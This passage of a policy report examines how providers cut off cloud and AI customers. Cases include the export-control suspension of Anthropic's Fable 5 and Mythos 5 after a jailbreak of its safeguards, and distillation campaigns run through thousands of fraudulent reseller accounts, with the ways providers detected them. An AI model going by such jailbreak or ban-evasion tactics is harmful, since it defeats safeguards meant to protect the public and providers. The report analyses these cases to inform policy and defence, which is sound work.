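Microsoft announced the cut-off 50 days after the Guardian's August article. In September, the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its archive of up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of that article. Its intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. If this report is correct, the unit still had the recordings after Microsoft cut off the tools it had been using.

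The time needed to copy data depends on its size and the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second.

The table compares the reported archive with the files of a model that has 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. A full checkpoint also includes the data needed to resume training, and can take up about a terabyte.

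| What the customer copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.14 TB | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Full training checkpoint of that model | about 1 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Archive reported by the Guardian | 8,000 TB | 74 days | 7 days |

With a fast connection, fifty days was enough time to move even the archive. An AI developer could copy its most valuable files elsewhere in the time its provider takes to hold a meeting about suspending it. A provider that wants to prevent this has to cut off access before the customer expects it, as Microsoft did with Nayara.

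Nayara had no warning, although nobody accused it of misusing Microsoft's services. The intelligence unit had seven weeks before the cut-off, even though Microsoft acted because of how the unit used the services. Microsoft could apply the sanctions by checking a name against a public list, but it had to investigate the allegations against the unit.

While it investigates a customer, a provider could block large outgoing transfers and deletions and let the customer's other work continue. Cloud companies already meter outgoing data, because they often charge for it. But Microsoft would have had to impose such a block in early August based on a newspaper article it had not checked. If the article had been wrong, Microsoft would have held a government's files for no good reason. A provider that wants this option needs to put it in the contract beforehand.

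### Shenzhen University rents chips through AWS

Microsoft learned of the Israeli project while it was still running on Azure. By contrast, Shenzhen University, a Chinese state institution, seems to have attracted no attention when it bought access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through AWS. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals*, by Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, describes how the purchase came to light in August 2024, when Reuters reporters read Chinese procurement documents.

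The university paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to use an AWS account for an unspecified project, according to a March 2024 document. It got the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. The reporters reviewed more than 50 such documents and found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. The four that named AWS all went through Chinese intermediaries.

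The rental was legal at the time, and AWS said it complied with all applicable laws. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at AWS had noticed the university. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers in spring 2026, and uses the case to argue for one.

The order was also tiny. AWS's list price for a server with eight H100s was then about $98 an hour, so $28,000 would have paid for about 285 hours, or 12 days on one server. That is roughly 2,300 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of what DeepSeek reported using for V3's final training run. Identity checks limited to very large customers would not have caught the order. It would also have been far below the 758 H100s at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence.

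AWS could evidently check which chips an account had used once someone identified the account. The Reuters documents also included an order worth 85,000 yuan from Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college that expected access to a cluster of more than 4,000 A100s. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that most of the order was for skills training, and that the small cloud portion "did not use any of the restricted AI chips". A procurement document is therefore weak evidence of what a customer actually ran, and that may be true of Shenzhen University as well.

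The same documents include a bigger order that is harder to dismiss. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, and the US government put the university on the Entity List a month later. Reuters could not find out which cloud company supplied the servers. The servers may have been in China, where no American provider could have switched them off.

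Intermediaries make it harder to cut off only one user, even after someone has discovered who that user is. If Yunda had put several customers on one AWS account, closing it would have cut off all of them. If AWS had closed only Shenzhen University's account, the university could have asked Yunda for another, or bought one from a different reseller for about the same price.

### What is different about rented accelerators

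Nayara struggled mainly because it needed its old emails and files every day and Microsoft had the only convenient copy. A company training a model can protect itself more easily, because training programs already save checkpoints regularly in case chips fail. If a developer with 1,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, an unannounced shutdown destroys at most an hour of work, or 1,000 chip-hours.

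But the developer keeps its progress only if it can reach the last checkpoint. If all the copies are stored with the provider that suspended service, the developer is in Nayara's position and may lose months of training if the provider deletes them. A copy with another company costs little, roughly $20 to $25 a month per terabyte of ordinary cloud storage. Since July 2025, developers in countries that might face sanctions have had good reason to keep one, and each publicized cut-off probably leaves the next customer better prepared.

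Replacing the machines is much harder than copying the files. Nayara could get mailboxes from Rediff within days because email runs on ordinary servers, which are plentiful. A developer that loses 1,000 connected H100s needs another provider with 1,000 available in one place, and may have to wait months or pay far more. Splitting the job among ten providers with 100 each would help little, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly over very fast links.

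When accelerators are scarce, a justified cut-off is more effective, because a customer that still has its checkpoint may not find other machines on which to resume training. Scarcity also makes it harder to reverse a cut-off that was a mistake. When Microsoft reopened Nayara's accounts, the mailboxes were still there. An accelerator provider can reopen an account just as easily, but by then it may have rented the machines to someone else under a one-year contract.

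The provider could keep the machines idle until the dispute is over. For 1,000 chips and a suspension as long as Nayara's, 192,000 chip-hours would go unused. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the provider would forgo $576,000, and would probably want the customer's contract to specify who pays.

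## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer worldwide, whereas Microsoft's two suspensions each affected a single customer. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model.

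Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only about 50 organizations had access to it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. They used it for defensive security work under an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing.

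### From launch to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak), and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, about 24 hours of discussions followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was limited.

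| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and demand that it take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected US organizations to use Mythos 5 |
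| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Reports often mention a 90-minute deadline but disagree about when it began. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company was given 90 minutes during the 1 pm phone call (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter. The phone call seems more likely, because Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, which leaves no room for a grace period. If so, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still running, and the letter arrived almost three hours later.

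Anthropic resisted the officials' requests for hours, but shut the models down within about four hours and 40 minutes of receiving a formal order. Most of the time between Jassy's warning and the shutdown was spent arguing about whether to act.

### An "is informed" letter for a model

The order was an "is informed" letter, a type of letter BIS had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

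A foreign national here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The letter covered such people inside the United States as well as abroad, under the doctrine of deemed exports, which treats showing controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco as exporting it to France. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before its own foreign employees could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that some of them may have been the researchers best placed to fix the jailbreak.

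Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the letter also required Anthropic to get a licence to serve people with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian schoolteacher.

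Commerce could act this quickly partly because the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, don't have to approve "is informed" letters. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could impose the licence requirement in an afternoon, but a licence application under it would have involved four departments and might have taken 90 days.

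Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the emerging-technology law requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters in general doesn't settle whether it did.

### Is answering an API request an export?

Suppose a user in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, which runs on a server in the United States. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things in this exchange that the government might call an export: the model weights, the answer, and access to the running model.

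The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but the user in Toronto never receives them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them.

A model's answer does cross the border, and US export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so detailed instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the two models rather than particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help build. This theory might justify blocking a small class of answers, but it can't easily justify blocking a recipe or a translation.

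The government would then have to treat access itself as a "release" of technology, but BIS's published advice had for years suggested that it is not one. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on when offering software through the cloud. BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code.

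The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, access gradually transfers technology.

The Harvard essay answers the distillation argument with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a converted form called object code. Experts can sometimes work back from object code to source code, with difficulty, but the export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one. The distillation argument also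 applies much better to a customer who sends millions of systematic questions than to one who asks ten a day, so it is a weak reason to exclude every foreigner.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called its application novel and uncertain. The doubts about treating access as an export seem stronger than the arguments for it, especially since the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS the power to control remote access. When BIS restricted rented accelerators in November, it attached the licence requirement to the chips, which avoided the question of whether access is an export.

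Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The suit might have led to a ruling on the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably removed most of the reason for a quick decision. Anthropic had disagreed with the order but obeyed it. A supplier that keeps its service running to test such an order risks criminal penalties if the order is upheld.

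### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Commerce had not ordered a general shutdown, but officials may well have wanted one. They had asked for one by phone, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays reports that the aim was to force Anthropic to withdraw the models while the government assessed them. Export-control law let Commerce restrict foreigners' access but not Americans'. Because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart, the restriction in effect applied to everyone.

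An AI company usually knows a user's email address, payment card and IP address, but none of these shows nationality. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, a French researcher in Boston would have kept access, while an American on holiday in Paris would have lost it.

Business customers are harder to sort. A software company in Ohio might use one API key to send Anthropic requests from 300 hospitals. Anthropic sees a single American customer and doesn't know who typed each request. The software company may not know the citizenship of the hospitals' nurses either. Greenberg Traurig adds that requests can come from internal tools and automated agents, some of which select a model without anyone deciding to use it.

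To exclude only foreign nationals on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic would have had to check each individual user's passport, birth certificate or residence permit beforehand, and update the record when someone's status changed. Business customers would have had to check their own employees and users, and attach the result to every request. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer Claude through their clouds, would have had to do the same. Anthropic's servers could then have refused any request for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 that lacked proof of eligibility.

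Building the last part would be fairly simple, but collecting the documents takes time. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If an automated system could check 10,000 people a minute, it would take about a week to check 100 million. In the four hours and 40 minutes between the letter and the shutdown, it would have checked 2.8 million, less than 3 percent of that 100 million.

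Preparing for such an order would have been expensive and intrusive. Heim and colleagues favour limiting cloud providers' identity checks to very large customers, but checks like these wouldn't have helped, because the order applied even to someone asking a single question. Millions of people would have had to show an AI company their passports in case a government one day restricted a model by nationality, and many would have chosen a competitor instead.

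Sorting by organization is much easier. In his second letter, of 26 June, Lutnick named approved organizations and exempted their foreign employees too. Anthropic could comply because it knew which organizations were asking for Mythos 5, even if it didn't know every employee's nationality.

The June shutdown was fast and affected only the two models, but it cut off all their users. Each API request specifies a model, so Anthropic could refuse requests for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while serving its other models. A provider of rented machines usually can't block individual models this way. If a US company had 40 employees using Fable 5 and six were foreign nationals, all 40 lost access, although the order concerned only those six.

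Because the shutdown applied to every user, it was harder to evade than a nationality filter would have been. A foreign user could have got around a filter by borrowing an American colleague's account, but no account gave access to Fable 5 after 10 pm on 12 June.

### What users lost and what they kept

Sessions with Fable 5 ended in errors, and programs that sent requests to either model received error messages. Other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, worked as before. Developers could often get a program running again by switching to one of these models in its settings.

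A company that had tested Fable 5 on its own documents would have to repeat the tests after switching models, since another model may make different mistakes. Greenberg Traurig told companies to check their promises to customers and their rules on handling data before they switched. It also advised them to look for software that automatically adopted the newest model, which might have started using Fable 5 without anyone noticing.

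The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. The model had been available for only three days, so few of them can have relied on it heavily. A similar shutdown after a year of use would do far more damage.

Like other API customers, those who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept only the answers, code and documents they had saved. But anyone who has downloaded an openly released model, such as China's Kimi K2.7, can keep using it whatever a government orders.

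The shutdown could only prevent new requests. Anyone who had already used the jailbreak kept the results, and a list of software flaws obtained on 10 June would remain useful to an attacker until someone fixed them. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic still had the conversations from launch day and could search them for misuse, because it kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

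### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, he said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards in a way that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). White House officials called the export controls a last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk evaluation.

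Anthropic described a much smaller problem on the night of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

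On 30 June, the company said that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned. It said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and named eight of them, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. She said Amazon had used the model the way defenders do. More than 80 security specialists, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter opposing the restrictions, which they argued made it harder to find and fix flaws.

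The comparison with other models is good evidence that this result gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have unlocked. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's specialists were more reassured than its order suggested. Kessler cited the government's risk assessment without describing its findings.

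*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Under an incremental-risk test, the government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools don't. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak doesn't justify controls under this test. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability justifies controls even if other models have it. Hoefer thinks critics underestimate the second approach, because a government that waits for proof may act only after the ability has spread.

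Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, similarly argues for stopping access first and settling the technical questions later. That is reasonable when the possible harm is irreversible and the pause is short, but this pause lasted more than 18 days for Fable 5's users. If the ability to find such flaws was enough on its own to justify the pause, the government should have restricted other models too, which it reportedly had no plans to do.

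Some observers suspected that the order had more to do with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but Sacks denied this. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

### The terms of return

Commerce allowed the more dangerous model, Mythos 5, back first. In the 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the model's licence requirement for organizations listed in an annex. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved US companies and federal agencies at more than 100. Mythos 5 was easier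 to release under supervision because its users were few and known, while Fable 5 was open to anyone.

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, to assign staff to work with government testers, and to set aside computing power for them.

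Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale might have shortened the argument of 11 and 12 June, since the two sides disagreed mainly about the first two criteria. But Anthropic proposed the scale for companies to use, and Commerce is not obliged to follow it.

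Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return on cloud platforms later. Subscribers on several plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. Mythos 5 came back only for selected US organizations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, but said it was still coordinating with the government about them.

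Customers could do nothing to regain access sooner, because they had broken no rule and had nothing to correct. The four members of Congress had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access. His letters cite "diversion risks" and safeguards but set no measurable standard. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer doesn't follow the voluntary government review process in a June executive order. Other developers may therefore receive similar letters, without knowing what findings would lead to one or what would end the restrictions.

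### The reaction of allied governments

Britain asked Washington for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that they would rather lift the restriction for everyone than for a single ally. Anthropic also couldn't identify British citizens, so exempting them would have raised the same problem as the original order. Commerce could have exempted named British organizations instead, as it later exempted American ones.

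Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", and used the shutdown to argue for more "sovereign AI capability". He meant AI that Britain can keep using without another country's permission. In a video described by TechYes, he said, "We treat every other threat to our sovereignty with deadly seriousness", and complained that Britain had not learned to treat this one the same. He did not name Anthropic or the United States. He also linked the issue to defence, because armed forces use the most capable models in drones and cyber security.

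*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that politicians elsewhere drew similar conclusions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla said that Europe could not keep building on technology a foreign government can switch off overnight. EU regulators have some powers to make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but they can't make an American company keep one available against US orders. At the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against depending on a single provider.

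Replacing American models would be slow. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, but Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* concludes that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The European Commission had proposed a law in early June that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller models that need less computing power rather than try to match the largest American ones. No supplier could switch off such a model if a hospital ran it on its own machines, though its answers would probably be worse than Fable 5's.

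## Banned API customers who came back through other accounts

Banning particular customers is harder to enforce than withdrawing a model from everyone. After Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all customers in June 2026, nobody could get it back by opening a second account. But when a service keeps running for other customers, the supplier has to recognize the banned ones whenever they sign up under another name. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced this problem with users in China.

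### Blocking by location

ChatGPT was unavailable in mainland China in 2024, but many start-ups there built products on OpenAI's API, according to Verdict (2024). In late June, OpenAI reportedly emailed them to say that it did not support their region and would take additional steps to block such traffic starting on 9 July. ITPro Today's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools* explains that the policy was not new. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which had their own models to sell, encouraged the developers to switch.

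A location block relies mainly on the IP address that comes with every request, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. Databases match most addresses to a country, so a supplier can automatically refuse traffic from China without knowing who the customer is. But the supplier sees only the address of the last computer on the route, so if a company in Hangzhou runs its program on a rented server in Singapore, the request appears to come from Singapore.

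A customer may also be passing on requests from other people. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received one of OpenAI's warnings and tried to comply by blocking traffic from unsupported regions. The developer had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which key the traffic was coming through.

### Blocking by ownership

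In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting companies by who owns them, regardless of where their requests come from. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bans companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China. Anthropic said Chinese companies had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. It worried that Chinese law could compel them to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operated.

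Location and ownership tests can give opposite results for the same customer:

| Customer | Location test | Ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company connecting from Shanghai | Blocked | Blocked |
| Its wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Blocked |
| American company's office in Shanghai | Blocked | Allowed |
| Singaporean company with local owners, in Singapore | Allowed | Allowed |

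Anthropic applies both tests, so only the last of these customers may use Claude.

Indirect ownership can be hard to calculate. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60 percent of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60 percent of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group 36 percent of the start-up, which is below the limit. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the start-up. Under its sanctions rules, the US Treasury follows the chain of majority stakes and would count the start-up as owned by the group. Anthropic did not say how it calculates indirect ownership, but its ban also covers any company whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported region, so the start-up is probably banned either way.

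An API request doesn't show who owns the customer. Anthropic has to ask the customer or check company registers, and neither helps if the customer signed up under a false name. The ban therefore works best against subsidiaries that are open about who owns them. There seem to have been many of those, since TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. TRT World calls it the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers by ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had done so the year before.

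### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Less than six months later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They allegedly did this for distillation, which here means training their own models on Claude's outputs.

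A developer first sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers. It then gives the student the same prompts and adjusts the student's weights to make the saved answers more likely. The usual measure of how far the student still has to go is the loss,

loss = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ],

where p₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first word of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it assigns to the second word once it has seen the first, and so on. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If training raises the probability of one word from 1 percent to 50 percent, that word's share of the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7. Repeated over millions of answers, this makes the student respond more and more like the teacher.

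Anthropic says distillation is legitimate in itself, and AI companies often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects to competitors using distillation to acquire abilities that would have taken them much longer and cost much more to develop on their own.

The three alleged campaigns differed greatly in size:

| Developer | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted from Claude |
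|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and operate computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths.

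Anthropic says the developers went through commercial resellers, which run large pools of accounts and sell access to Claude and other leading models. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The accounts were spread over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

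### Finding the accounts together

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Over two months, that would be about 11 a day, which is fewer than many programmers send. Volume alone would give Anthropic no reason to look at such an account, and closing it would remove only one of the 24,000.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, each account handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average, about five times the overall average. Accounts that busy are easier to notice and more worthwhile to close.

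Closing a reseller's accounts all at once disrupts it more than closing them one by one. Suppose a reseller has 20,000 accounts and can open 500 new ones a day. If the supplier finds and closes 500 a day, the reseller can replace them as fast as they are closed. If the supplier works out which accounts belong to the reseller and closes all 20,000 in one afternoon, the reseller needs 40 days to rebuild the pool.

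Anthropic connected the accounts by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. DeepSeek's accounts allegedly shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced some of them to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Repetition in the prompts was another clue. One request to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

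Other companies saw parts of the same activity, and some of what they saw supported Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. This serves much the same purpose as the common reporting that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A supplier that closes the accounts as soon as it discovers such a campaign may miss others that belong to the same group, but if it keeps watching instead, it continues to supply the campaign with answers.

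Automated detection can also lead a supplier to close the wrong accounts. Suppose a supplier has 10 million honest accounts and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. It would suspend 10,000 honest users while catching 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Asking for more documents at sign-up avoids some of these mistakes but makes access harder for everyone who must provide them. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

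### How strong is the accusation?

None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic or to journalists when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic said it was highly confident about which developer was behind each campaign, but it did not publish account records that outsiders could check. It cited shared payment methods and metadata pointing to named employees, which would be hard to explain as coincidence. It also found that the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans, which would prove little alone. The number of exchanges is probably less certain than who was behind them, because at least one reseller mixed in other customers' requests.

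Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long lobbied for export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and so does not show that the controls have failed. The figures do not establish that. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model. By comparison, 150,000 exchanges could have taught DeepSeek's models some useful skills but can hardly explain their overall ability.

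MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so they could have had a much larger effect. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because a coding agent may need many exchanges to finish one task. At 50 exchanges per task, 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks.

In the summer of 2026, Americans accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. China's Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct response to that accusation. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Some American evidence supports the second claim. In 2026, Elon Musk admitted under oath that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models in violation of OpenAI's terms of service,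 and OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites that admission against him.

Anthropic's post accuses the three developers of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that it had accused them of breaking "corporate law". Anthropic can close an account just for breaking its rules, but a government that wanted to punish the developers would have to show that they had broken a law.

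### What a ban leaves behind

If an average exchange takes up 10 kilobytes of text, 16 million exchanges take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Anthropic can close every account that produced them, but the developer keeps the answers and any student model it has trained on them. The student has its own weights and runs on the developer's machines, so Anthropic can't switch it off. If the developer publishes those weights, anyone can download them. Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the safeguards built into Claude.

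Suing over the student model would also be difficult. Anthropic's terms bind whoever opened the account, which may have been a reseller. A developer that bought access from the reseller may have no agreement with Anthropic, just as the operator of the smuggled Blackwell system in Shanghai had promised nothing to Gigabyte.

A ban does more damage when a developer needs the teacher model throughout training. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. The student model keeps producing new answers that need grading, so a developer that loses access halfway through has to find another grader or train one on the grades it has saved.

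A banned developer also can't train on answers from later models. A student model keeps what it learned from last year's answers, but the developer needs new ones to copy what the teacher model has learned since. MiniMax evidently cared about this, because it moved much of its traffic to the new Claude model within a day.

A company also needs accelerators to train on the answers it has saved, so those answers are much less useful if it is short of computing power. The day after Anthropic's accusation, Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Zhipu, one of the companies that had courted OpenAI's Chinese users in 2024, was calling for help with a shortage of computing power.

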